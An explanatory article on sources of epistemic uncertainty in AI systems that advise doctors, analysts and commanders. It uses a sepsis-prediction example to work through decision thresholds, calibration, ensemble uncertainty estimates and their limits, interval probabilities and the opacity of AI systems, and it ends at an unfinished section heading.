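# Sources of epistemic uncertainty in AI systems that advise on high-stakes decisions

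## AI advice and the decisions that rest on it

An AI adviser is an AI system whose output informs a human's decision. Doctors consult such systems about patients, intelligence analysts about the intentions of other states, and military commanders about the position of enemy forces. The decision-maker is the person who receives the advice and is responsible for what follows. Some of that person's uncertainty comes from the situation itself. For example, a patient with a fever may or may not be developing a dangerous infection, and the available tests may not settle the matter. The rest is about the adviser, because a decision-maker seldom knows how often the system is right in similar cases. Someone who misjudges this can act wrongly even when the advice seems clear.

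### A score, a written answer and a battlefield picture

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body injures itself while responding to an infection. Hospitals try to catch it early because each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Many American hospitals rely on a program from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records. The second version of its sepsis model, released in 2022, scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes the hospital's chosen threshold, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using this version by August 2025.

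A language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to write replies to questions, gives its advice in words. A clinician can type in symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values and get back a list of possible diagnoses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, describes software with this function in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), whatever technique the software uses. The FDA expects the clinician to review, revise and finalise the diagnosis. The reply may contain no number, in which case a word such as "probably" is the only sign of uncertainty, if there is any.

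Military decision support systems are older than either. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) defines them as model-based platforms that process data to assist decision-makers, and dates them to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. MetaConstellation, from the American software company Palantir, is a current example. It merges feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media, and picks out vehicles and structures. Palantir says it also notifies operators when conditions they have set are met. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a Georgetown University framework for commanders considering such tools, lists tasks that range from mapping friendly and enemy units to selecting artillery targets and forecasting whether a plan will succeed.

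Wood and colleagues want critics to name the particular system they have in mind, because an objection to one often fails against another. This is one reason to consider sepsis scores, written advice and merged maps separately. Anyone with the records can compare a sepsis score with the number of patients who fell ill, but a paragraph of prose or a merged map contains much less that can be checked by counting.

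### From past cases to a number

Developers build most current advisers by machine learning, which means they let a program adjust itself to examples, called training data, instead of writing out its rules. For a sepsis model, the examples are records of past patients, each labeled to show whether the patient developed sepsis. Developers usually set some records aside as held-out test data and compare the program's predictions with what happened to those patients. A good result shows that the program has learned something more general than the individual records in its training data.

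Test results from past patients support a claim about new patients only to the extent that the two groups are alike. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. The shift can be harder to see in a hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools and found that their accuracy was lower, and varied much more, than the developer had reported.

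Many advisers output the probability of an event, but others output a number that only resembles a probability. A higher Epic score means a higher risk of sepsis, but the score is "not an absolute probability", as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) write in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Wong and colleagues calculated the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each of four health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, although every site had tuned the model on its own past patients. With those thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alarm at Michigan but not at Emory.

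To decide whether to act on a probability, a decision-maker needs a decision threshold, the probability above which acting is worthwhile. The right threshold depends on how bad it would be to act when action isn't needed and how bad it would be not to act when it is. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that clinicians and patients can reasonably set different thresholds.

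### A sepsis adviser that reports 30%

In an invented example, an AI sepsis adviser reports that a patient has a 30% risk, and the doctor can treat now or wait. Treating a patient who does not have sepsis causes 1 unit of harm, which stands for side effects, wasted resources and the spread of antibiotic resistance. Failing to treat a patient who has it causes 4 units. The two correct choices cause none.

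If the true risk is *p*, the average loss from treating is 1 × (1 − *p*), because treatment is needless when the patient is well, and the average loss from waiting is 4 × *p*. The two are equal when 1 − *p* = 4*p*, so *p* = 1/(1+4), or 20%. Above that, the doctor should treat. At a true risk of 30%, the average loss is 0.7 from treating and 1.2 from waiting, so the adviser's report leads to the right decision.

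Now suppose that only 10% of the patients for whom the adviser reports a 30% chance of illness are ill. The expected loss is then 0.9 from treating and 0.4 from waiting. The doctor still sees 30%, reasons correctly from it, and treats when waiting would be better.

| Patients given "30%" who are in fact ill | Average cost of treating | Average cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.2 | Treat |
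| 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 | Wait |

The error does harm here because it crosses the treatment threshold. If 25% or 60% of these patients had been ill, the report would still have been wrong, but treating them would still have been right. When the error does cross the threshold, the loss is 0.5 units per patient, or 50 units per hundred patients, which is as much as the loss from twelve or thirteen missed cases.

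The four-to-one ratio is an illustration from the literature on medical decisions. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%, and infers that he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* starts with the four-to-one ratio and derives the 20% threshold from it.

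Practising clinicians may set a different threshold. *Clinical validation of an AI-based blood testing device for diagnosis and prognosis* summarises a survey by Taylor and colleagues of 153 practising clinicians, who started antibiotics at about a 69% probability of infection. The threshold was 55% for severely ill patients and 84% for mildly ill ones. By the arithmetic above, a 69% threshold implies that a needless course of antibiotics is more than twice as bad as a missed infection. The survey used written cases and asked about infection in general, so it does not refute a 20% threshold for sepsis, but it suggests that nobody should treat the invented weights for these two errors as a medical finding.

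With the same harm values, the better response to a real alert can depend on the hospital. At the alert level that caught 60% of cases, Wong and colleagues found that 13% of flagged patients in Michigan had sepsis, against 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. If treatment were the only possible response to an alert, treating everyone flagged in Oregon would have an expected harm of 0.74 per patient, compared with 1.04 for waiting. Waiting would be better in Michigan, where the expected harm would be 0.87 for treating and 0.52 for waiting. Actual alerts mostly lead to a closer look at the patient, which does less harm than treatment and is worth doing at a lower risk of sepsis. But a doctor who got used to treating every flagged patient in Oregon and did the same in Michigan would be making the mistake in the table.

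### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is most obviously high-stakes when a mistake could lead to large or irreversible harm. Sepsis kills an estimated ten million or more people a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025), and a commander cannot recall a strike that has hit the wrong building. Harm on this scale makes each unit in the example represent more, so an error of 0.5 units is more serious. When the harm is irreversible, the usual remedy of noticing the mistake and undoing it is unavailable.

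High-stakes decisions tend to offer few repetitions to learn from. Suppose an AI adviser reported a 30% risk of illness for each of ten patients, and their doctor found that one was ill. That result would occur about 39% of the time if the true rate were 10%, and about 12% of the time if it were 30%. It favours the lower rate, but too weakly to justify overruling the adviser. After several hundred patients, there would be little doubt about which rate was closer to the truth.

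A large hospital system can collect enough cases to check probability estimates statistically. Wong and colleagues had data on 227,091 hospital encounters, 7,401 of them with sepsis. Generals and intelligence analysts usually cannot collect that many. If a general estimates a 70% chance of victory and loses, the estimate may have been bad or the general may have been unlucky. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of national security officials, notes that important events in this field are so rare that statistical checks are hard. The problem is worse in military coalitions. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes analysts who must use a partner country's software on data unlike its training data, with no chance to practise on it first.

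Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. The FDA holds that urgency makes this bias worse because the user has no time to consider anything else. Some advisory software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. For this reason, the FDA does not extend the exemption to software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, and it names sepsis alarms among the products that remain devices. In the example, a doctor with an hour could repeat a blood test before acting on the 30%, but one with only two minutes would have to rely on the number and a first impression.

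The remaining feature is personal accountability. Probasco and colleagues call humans the last line of defence for keeping military advisers within international humanitarian law, which puts a heavy burden on people who may have no means of inspecting the system. Accountability may also distort their choices. A doctor who treats a healthy patient can point to the adviser's 30% estimate, while one who waits and loses a patient has to explain why she set it aside. Following the adviser can therefore look prudent even when the expected loss is 0.9 from treating and 0.4 from waiting. Other decision-makers may ignore good advice because they could not defend having trusted it.

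### Deciding without the adviser

People would not necessarily do better without AI. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* draws on surveys of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who estimated the chances that statements about international affairs were true. Statements to which they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those to which they gave 10% were true 32% of the time. The officials answered quickly, so the results reflect intuition rather than finished analysis, but intuition is often all that officials under pressure have. Finished analysis can instead be too cautious, as Mandel and Barnes found in a study, cited in the article, of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts.

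Doctors make diagnostic errors too. Sokol and colleagues put the rate at one or two per cent in visual specialities such as radiology and dermatology, and at around fifteen per cent in many other areas of medicine. They attribute most of these errors to faulty judgement, for example under time pressure, and only a minority to missing knowledge. Two notable habits are anchoring, which means holding on to a first impression despite later evidence, and premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before considering the necessary evidence. Both seem to be more common among experts.

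Sepsis is especially hard to judge by eye. *Physician agreement on the diagnosis of sepsis in the intensive care unit* reports that 60 of 106 patients whom physicians unanimously judged not to have sepsis had received antibiotics. Treating them may still have been the right decision. A doctor who treats everyone with a true risk of 30% will treat seven patients who don't need it for every three who do, and under the assumptions in the example, she should treat them all.

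The fair comparison is between the decisions the same person would make with and without the adviser. Suppose the adviser reports a 30% chance of illness for each of a hundred patients, ten of whom are ill. A doctor who follows the report treats them all, for a total loss of 90 units. If she would have treated them all anyway, the false report makes no difference. If she would have waited in every case, her loss without the adviser would have been 40, so following it adds 50. If she is a good diagnostician who would have treated eight of the ill patients and twenty of the healthy ones, her loss would have been 28, so following the adviser adds 62. A bad adviser therefore does more harm when it replaces better judgement.

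Good advice improves a poor judge's decisions, and Tomsett and colleagues cite several studies in which people and AI systems together did better than either alone. That result depends on appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and overriding it when it is not. To do this, the doctor has to know something about how reliable the 30% is.

### Four open questions about the 30%

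Four things can keep a doctor from knowing how far to trust an AI system's estimate that a patient has a 30% chance of sepsis. The first is opacity, which means that the people who rely on the system cannot tell how it reaches its outputs. The doctor therefore does not know which facts about the patient produced the estimate, or whether a clinician would accept them as reasons. The second is weak theoretical grounding. Nobody has a causal or mathematical account of why the system's predictions should hold in untested cases, so the doctor cannot say why a pattern among earlier patients should extend to this one. The third is poor data, which may be wrong, missing or drawn from the wrong people. The doctor may not know which patients the estimate is based on, or who decided that they had sepsis. The fourth is deliberate manipulation. Where someone stands to gain from a wrong decision, they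 may have tampered with the records or the system to produce the 30% figure.

With full answers to all four questions, the doctor would know how far to trust the number but would still have some doubt about the patient. This is why specialists separate aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to lack of knowledge.

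## Uncertainty from chance and from ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even for someone who fully understood the process producing the outcomes, whereas epistemic uncertainty would not. *Position* (Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) uses roulette to explain the difference. A gambler at a wheel she knows is fair cannot predict the next spin, but she knows how often each number will come up in the long run, so her uncertainty is aleatoric. A gambler who has to choose between several wheels, without knowing whether any of them favours certain numbers, also has epistemic uncertainty, which she could reduce by watching the wheels for a while. If a doctor knows that exactly 30% of patients with a certain record have sepsis, her remaining doubt about the next such patient is aleatoric. If she cannot tell whether the rate is 10% or 50%, she has epistemic uncertainty as well.

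The line between chance and ignorance moves when someone takes a new measurement. Two patients with identical records may differ in their blood lactate, which often rises in severe infection. If a model never receives lactate values, the difference in their outcomes looks like chance. Once a nurse measures the lactate, some of that apparent chance disappears. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, notes that supposedly irreducible uncertainty can shrink when a model receives more facts. The same difficulty arises whenever a chatbot could ask the patient another question, a case Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci discuss in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). They also report a view from engineering, held by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" only record which uncertainties a modeller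 intends to reduce. The sepsis example avoids most of this difficulty if the facts on record stay fixed. Aleatoric uncertainty is then the doubt that would remain for someone who knew those facts and the true rate.

### Splitting the uncertainty in a prediction

Researchers often measure uncertainty by entropy. For an event with probability *p*, the entropy is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when the event is certain or impossible, and it reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats when the probability is 50%. A 30% risk has an entropy of 0.611 nats.

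The internal numbers that a model adjusts during training are its parameters. Many different settings of them may fit the training data about equally well and yet imply different risks for the same patient. The standard decomposition, which Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, trace to work by Gal in 2016, uses this fact to split the total uncertainty in two:

H(*Y* | *x*, *D*) = E[H(*Y* | *x*, *θ*)] + I(*Y*; *θ* | *x*, *D*)

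Here *Y* is the outcome (sepsis or no sepsis), *x* is the patient's record, *D* is the training data and *θ* is one setting of the parameters. H stands for entropy, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the entropy of the final prediction, which averages over all the plausible settings. E is also an average over settings, weighted by how plausible the training data make them, so the first term on the right is the average entropy of the separate predictions. Researchers read it as the aleatoric part. The last term, I, is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters. It measures how much learning the right setting would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, on average, and researchers read it as the epistemic part. It is zero if every plausible setting gives the same prediction.

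Developers can't work through every plausible setting of a large model, so they often train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. In the common version, the deep ensemble, the models are neural networks with the same design and training data. They differ only in their random starting values and the order in which they receive the examples.

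Suppose three models estimate a patient's risk of sepsis at 10%, 30% and 50%. The average is 30%, which gives a total entropy of 0.611. The entropies of the separate estimates are 0.325, 0.611 and 0.693, which average 0.543. The difference, 0.068, is the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If all three models gave 30%, the total entropy and the average of the separate entropies would both be 0.611, so the estimate would be zero.

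| Predictions | Total | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 50% | 0.611 | 0.543 | 0.068 |
| 30%, 30%, 30% | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |

A doctor who sees only the average gets the same 30% from both ensembles. If she must decide immediately whether to treat or wait, she loses nothing, because the expected losses in the sepsis example depend only on the average risk. The disagreement matters if she has time to find out more. Suppose one of the three disagreeing models is right, and each is equally likely to be. Treating immediately has an expected loss of 0.70. If she could first learn which model was right, she would wait at 10% and treat at 30% or 50%, and her expected loss would fall to 0.53. An inquiry that settled the matter would therefore be worth up to 0.17 units of harm per patient, whereas it appears to be worth nothing when all three models give 30%.

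The two estimates are harder to separate in real systems. Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve estimation methods, and Kirchhof and his co-authors report that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations of between 0.8 and 0.999, so cases that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), a study of programs that outline a part of the brain in scans, suggests one explanation. A poor scan is noisier and also differs from the scans in the training data, and the programs may disagree about it for either reason.

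### When more of the same data cannot help

Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, tests this definition on a small artificial problem. Every case belongs to one of two regions, and a hidden fact, *J*, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each outcome in the first region is a coin toss, whatever *J* is, while every outcome in the second equals *J*. All the training cases come from the first region, and the task is to predict the next outcome in the second.

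Cases from the first region give a program no information about *J*, so its uncertainty stays at 0.693 nats even after a million of them. None of that uncertainty is aleatoric, because anyone who knew *J* could predict the outcome with certainty. A single case from the second region reveals *J* and brings the uncertainty to zero. In an invented medical example, the first region is adults, the second is newborns, and *J* is whether a certain blood marker is a sign of sepsis in newborns. If the marker has no connection with sepsis in adults, a hospital could not learn *J* from any amount of adult data.

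The mutual information formula counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic. The usual definition counts none of it, because more training data does not remove it. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the formula and the definition. One defence is that "reducible" was always meant to cover uncertainty that some kind of data could reduce. Young accepts that most researchers would say this if asked, but replies that their software often relies on a narrower meaning, reducible by more data from the same source. Some programs respond to a high epistemic score by collecting more cases from that source, and some researchers validate an estimate by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows.

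Young's remedy is to divide uncertainty into three kinds:

- Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the hidden fact.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty would disappear with enough further cases from the same source.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty would disappear only with data from a different source.

A hospital with few records of adults should collect more, while a hospital with no records of newborns needs another source of information. A single score for epistemic uncertainty does not distinguish these situations.

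Real datasets usually include some of the cases that matter, but a very small share of them helps little. In a noisier version of the problem, the outcome in the second region matches *J* only 90% of the time. The epistemic part of the uncertainty is then 0.368 nats and the aleatoric part 0.325. By Young's bounds, ten cases from the second region would reduce the epistemic part to 0.006 or less. But if only one training case in 10,000 came from that region, at least a quarter of the epistemic part would remain after 7,800 training cases.

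### Models that agree because none of them knows

Young also trained ensembles of eight small neural networks on the noisier problem. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout, but the ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 nats early on to 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much training.

The networks agreed because their training worked. The result concerns networks trained on many versions of a problem, which learn the answer that does best on average. For a predictor that cannot determine *J*, that answer is 50%, and every network learned to give it. If half of them had predicted 10%, as if *J* were 0, and the other half 90%, as if *J* were 1, their disagreement would have correctly measured their ignorance. Similarly, three sepsis models may all predict 30% because the risk is 30%, or because none of them can distinguish a patient with a 10% risk from one with a 50% risk.

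Disagreement among an ensemble's members can also overstate epistemic uncertainty. When many different models fit the training data perfectly, the result of training depends partly on the random starting values. For simple linear models, Young proves that the variance of the ensemble's predictions grows with the square of the scale of those values. The developer chooses that scale, so the estimate can exceed the true epistemic uncertainty by any factor.

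Ensembles used in practice lie between these two extremes, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* (Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 7,664 men with prostate cancer to compare three ways of predicting who would die of it within 13 years. All three were equally good at giving higher probabilities to the men who died, and were well calibrated for patients like those in the training data. But their estimates of epistemic uncertainty differed markedly. The estimates from the ensemble and one type of Bayesian network were biased, while a method designed to become less certain with distance from the training cases did better. A hospital that compared the three only on accuracy and calibration would have had no reason to prefer that method.

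Distance from the training data mattered even more in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), which examines models that predict the effects of actions. The correlation between the models' disagreement and their error was 0.678 in situations like those in training, but only 0.027 in situations that arose from random behaviour. Disagreement was therefore almost useless as a warning in the situations where a user would most want one.

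*Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) reported a more encouraging result. When the researchers applied their model to a new group of patients, its epistemic estimates rose by between 21% and 47% on three measures of the disease, while its aleatoric estimates hardly changed, as the theory predicts. This shows that the epistemic estimates responded to the change in patients, but not that they rose enough.

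### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

Disagreement between networks can be a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty because it reflects only one of several things a developer may not know. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) distinguishes five sources of epistemic uncertainty. The examples in the table are invented.

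| Source | Meaning | Example for a sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | No setting of the model can represent the true pattern | The model adds up risk factors, but two of them are dangerous only together |
| Estimation bias | Training leads systematically away from the best setting | Training favours smooth patterns and flattens a sharp rise in risk |
| Data uncertainty | A different sample of patients would have produced a different model | The hospital happened to see few diabetic patients that year |
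| Procedural uncertainty | A different random start would have produced a different model | Two training runs on the same records give 25% and 35% |
| Distributional uncertainty | The new cases come from a different population | The model learned from adults, and the patient is a newborn |

The members of a deep ensemble share their data and design, so their disagreement measures only procedural uncertainty. To show how much this leaves out, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from an artificial data-generating process taken from earlier work by Rossellini and colleagues, and trained ten networks on each. The predictions varied more across all 200 networks than within an ordinary ensemble of ten. A hospital cannot repeat this experiment exactly, because it has only one set of past patients.

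Medical statisticians approximate data uncertainty by resampling: they draw patients at random from the records, with repeats, and rebuild the model each time. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, want every clinical model to come with a measure of this kind. Their example is CRASH, a tool for patients with head injuries, which gives one hypothetical patient a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. When they simulated models built from between 50 and 5,000 patients, the plausible risks for a single person often ranged from 0 to 100% with the smaller samples. Resampling covers only part of the problem. If the doctors who labelled the original records missed half of the sepsis cases, every resampled dataset would contain the same mistake.

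The strongest claim Jiménez and colleagues make is that existing methods wrongly count bias, the mistakes that ensemble members share, as noise. Suppose each network in an ensemble predicts a patient's lactate level and the likely size of its own error. For one type of patient the true level is always 4, but every network predicts 2. The networks learn how much noise to expect from their past errors, so they report a typical error of about 2. Their predictions are identical, so the epistemic estimate is zero. A doctor would conclude that lactate in these patients is unpredictable and that further research is pointless, when a better model could predict it exactly. Similarly, in the simulation, the ensemble reported a lot of noise and little epistemic uncertainty where the true curve was hard to learn and almost free of noise.

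Alamri and colleagues start from a measure of how unrealistic a model's predictions are and show that it is the sum of the aleatoric term, the epistemic term and a bias term. The bias term compares the average prediction with the true probability. If the average prediction is 30% and the true risk is 10%, the bias term is 0.154 nats, more than twice the epistemic term of 0.068 nats that came from the disagreement between 10%, 30% and 50%. A system can calculate the aleatoric and epistemic terms from its own predictions, but it would need to know the true risk to calculate the bias.

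Jiménez and colleagues therefore advise developers of safety-critical systems to check for bias separately, use several methods and treat any epistemic estimate as a lower bound. Treating the estimate as a lower bound is a sensible rule of thumb but not a guarantee, because Young's result on starting values shows that an ensemble can also overestimate epistemic uncertainty.

### Whether the estimates are still useful

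Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, replies that estimates of epistemic uncertainty can be trustworthy locally even if they miss part of the total. This reply depends on a property called epistemic calibration. An ensemble is epistemically calibrated if, among all the cases for which its members give the same set of predictions, the event always occurs with a frequency equal to the average of those predictions. The variance of the predictions then equals their average squared distance from the observed frequency.

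For all the patients to whom three models give sepsis risks of 10%, 30% and 50%, the variance of the predictions is 0.027. If 30% of these patients have sepsis, the average squared distance between the predictions and the actual rate is also 0.027, and the ensemble passes. If only 10% do, the distance is 0.067, so the variance understates the error. Three models that all predict 30% also pass if 30% of their patients have sepsis, because the variance and the distance are both zero.

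Hoarau calls this complementary to the argument of Jiménez and colleagues, and the two do measure error differently. Jiménez and colleagues call a model biased if it misses the true probability for a particular kind of patient. Hoarau compares predictions with the frequency in a group of patients who received the same predictions, and such a group might mix patients whose true probability is 10% with others whose true probability is 50%. Hoarau's standard is weaker but good enough for some purposes. A doctor deciding whether to treat everyone with a score of 30% needs only the frequency in the group, because it determines the average loss from treating and from waiting. She would do better with a model that separated the two kinds of patient, but meeting Hoarau's standard does not show whether such a model is possible.

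The test also needs outcomes from the right cases. In the first region of Young's problem, networks that all predict 50% pass perfectly because half of the outcomes there are positive. The test would not reveal that the true rate in the second region is 10% or 90%. Hoarau's experiments suggest that passing also depends on how well a model suits its task. Bayesian logistic regression, a simple statistical method, was almost perfectly calibrated in this sense on artificial data that matched its assumptions. On a set of photographs, it was among the worst of the methods designed to meet the criterion.

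Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the categories themselves are the problem. Researchers have only two terms to cover the spread of plausible parameters, the information that one more observation would bring, the long-run effect of more data, the noise in the outcomes and the accuracy of the model. Kirchhof and his co-authors give an example of the resulting confusion. Suppose a program has ruled out every possible value of a risk except 0% and 100%. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if the term refers to disagreement between the remaining candidates, and close to zero if it refers to how many remain.

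Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting instead from the decision and its possible harms. They define uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker should still expect after choosing the best action, given the model's predictions. For a 30% risk of sepsis, the best action is to treat, with an expected loss of 0.70 units. The reducible part is the amount by which a specified inquiry would lower this loss. If the models predict 10%, 30% and 50%, finding out which is right would lower it by 0.17, to 0.53. A different inquiry would give a different split, so what counts as reducible depends on what data would be collected, as Young also pointed out. This measure seems more useful to a doctor than a figure in nats, because she can compare it with the cost of a test. But it still depends on the model's own predictions. If the model predicts a 30% risk and the true risk is 10%, the expected loss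 from treating is 0.90 rather than 0.70.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a further type, "ontological uncertainty", which is doubt about whether a model has the right variables and categories. For instance, hospitals define sepsis in more than one way, and a model that predicts sepsis very precisely under one definition may not predict the condition a doctor has in mind.

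### Uncertainty about the system

Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that "uncertainty alone is not a reliable indicator of whether we can trust a model". This is because a doctor advised by an AI system must decide both whether to treat the patient and whether to rely on the system. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a walker at a fork in a trail, whose first-order decision is which path to take and whose second-order decision is how to choose, for example by following somebody's advice. The system's uncertainty about the patient bears on the doctor's first-order decision, whether to treat, while her uncertainty about the system bears on her second-order decision, whether to rely on it.

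An adviser's epistemic uncertainty can be small while a user's uncertainty about the adviser is large, or the reverse. An excellent adviser may report a probability of 30% with good reason and very little epistemic uncertainty, but a doctor who first used it this morning can't know that. Another adviser may be badly wrong in a way the doctor knows well. If she has learned from hundreds of patients that the true rate is 10% when it reports 30%, she can correct the number and still make good decisions.

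Opacity contributes mainly to the doctor's uncertainty about the system, because she is less able to judge whether the program's 30% makes sense for her patient. The program performs the same calculation and reports the same 30% whether or not anyone can follow its reasoning, and hiding the workings of an ensemble's members does not make them disagree more. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists opacity among the reasons why nobody can perfectly predict how current AI models will behave.

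Manipulation is also mainly a source of uncertainty for the doctor. If someone has changed a laboratory value in the patient's record, every model in the ensemble receives the same false value, and the models may agree closely on the wrong risk. But an altered record may also look so odd that the models disagree. Manchingal and Cuzzolin compared an ordinary image classifier with one designed to represent its own ignorance, using photographs of a pelican and a pug from a collection chosen to mislead such programs. Both classifiers misidentified both photographs, the ordinary one with confidences of 86.9% and 94.95%, and the other with confidences of only 32.93% and 3.96%. However, nobody had tampered with these photographs, and an attacker who could see the confidence score could look for a change that kept it high.

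Weak theoretical grounding and poor data affect both kinds of uncertainty. Resampling the records reveals a shortage of patients, so the system can report it, but resampling does not reveal wrong labels or a difference between adults and newborns that appears in no training case.

A doctor who doubts a system's 30% estimate needs evidence from outside the system, such as what happened to earlier patients with the same score. The system could also report that it is 90% confident in the estimate, but that number would come from the same training data, design and patient record. If she doubts the 30% because of any of these, she has equal reason to doubt the 90%.

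### Giving a range instead of a number

Until she has that evidence, the doctor can express her doubt about the adviser by replacing its 30% with a range, which risk analysts call an interval probability. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, an evaluator who might have put the chance of inaccurate output from an AI model at 40% says instead that it is between 25% and 50%. This means the evaluator believes inaccurate output is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses and no more likely than getting heads in one, but does not claim to know anything more exact.

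An interval probability looks like the interval that CRASH provides, but it describes what a person believes and can allow for opacity, possible tampering or anything else that makes her doubt the system. The CRASH interval describes how much the estimate would vary with another sample of patients, and a computer can calculate it from the records.

Manchingal and Cuzzolin argue that a single probability cannot distinguish chance from ignorance. Someone who knows that a roulette wheel is fair gives every number the same probability, and someone who knows nothing about the wheel may do the same. Manchingal and Cuzzolin allow that models with several layers of probability can represent ignorance. For example, the doctor could give a two-thirds chance to the adviser's "30%" being accurate and a one-third chance to the real probability being 10%. The average would be about 23%, and the weights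 would represent her doubt. But a doctor who has just met an opaque system may have no good reason to prefer these weights to equal ones, which would give an average of 20%, exactly the treatment threshold.

An interval can still settle a decision. With the harms in the sepsis example, a doctor who believes that the risk is between 25% and 50% should treat, because the whole range is above the threshold. If her range is 10% to 30%, the better choice depends on where in that range the risk falls, which she does not know. The expected loss is between 0.7 and 0.9 if she treats and between 0.4 and 1.2 if she waits. She should treat if she wants to avoid the highest possible expected loss. If she wants to limit how much worse her choice could be than the alternative, the two options are equal, since either could be worse by 0.5. Where there is time, the best response to such a range is probably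 to repeat a test or ask a colleague.

Wide intervals are easy to defend but of little use. Nobody can prove a range of 0 to 100% wrong, and a single patient's outcome cannot refute even a range of 10% to 30%. For this reason, Wilson and colleagues recommend that assessors also rate the knowledge behind a probability as strong, moderate or weak, based on the data, methods and assumptions used. Two doctors might both say "10% to 30%", one after following several hundred local patients and the other on a hunch, and without the rating their colleagues could not tell the difference.

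## Opacity of AI systems

An AI system is opaque to a person who cannot see why it produced a given output. The same system may be opaque to the doctor who uses it and clear to the engineer who built it, or opaque to both. A doctor who could see why a system reports a 30% risk of sepsis could judge the estimate without needing the outcomes of several hundred patients. If it depended mainly on a fast pulse, and she knew that the patient had just climbed the stairs, she could discount it. She cannot do this when the system is opaque to her.

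### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises Jenna Burrell's classification, which traces opacity to secrecy, complexity and users' lack of technical knowledge. Its example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect it, although its documentation indicates that the model is simple enough to understand. Disclosure would be enough to make such a system transparent. Intelligence analysts who have to use a partner country's software may also be unable to inspect it.

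Disclosing how a system works does little for a user without training. A commander might not understand a decision tree with forty branches, while an engineer could trace the path from the sensor readings to the recommendation. The engineer could not do this with a large neural network. Such a model may track anything from hundreds to trillions of variables, as Mishra points out in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, and nobody can keep that many in mind. Even if its developer published every parameter, experts could not say why the model gave a particular patient a figure of 30%.

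A system can also be opaque because experts lack the time to understand it, even if they could in principle, according to Wood and Rebera (2026) in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. If developers retrain a military system every few weeks, a new version may replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it.

### How a system learns and what it has learned

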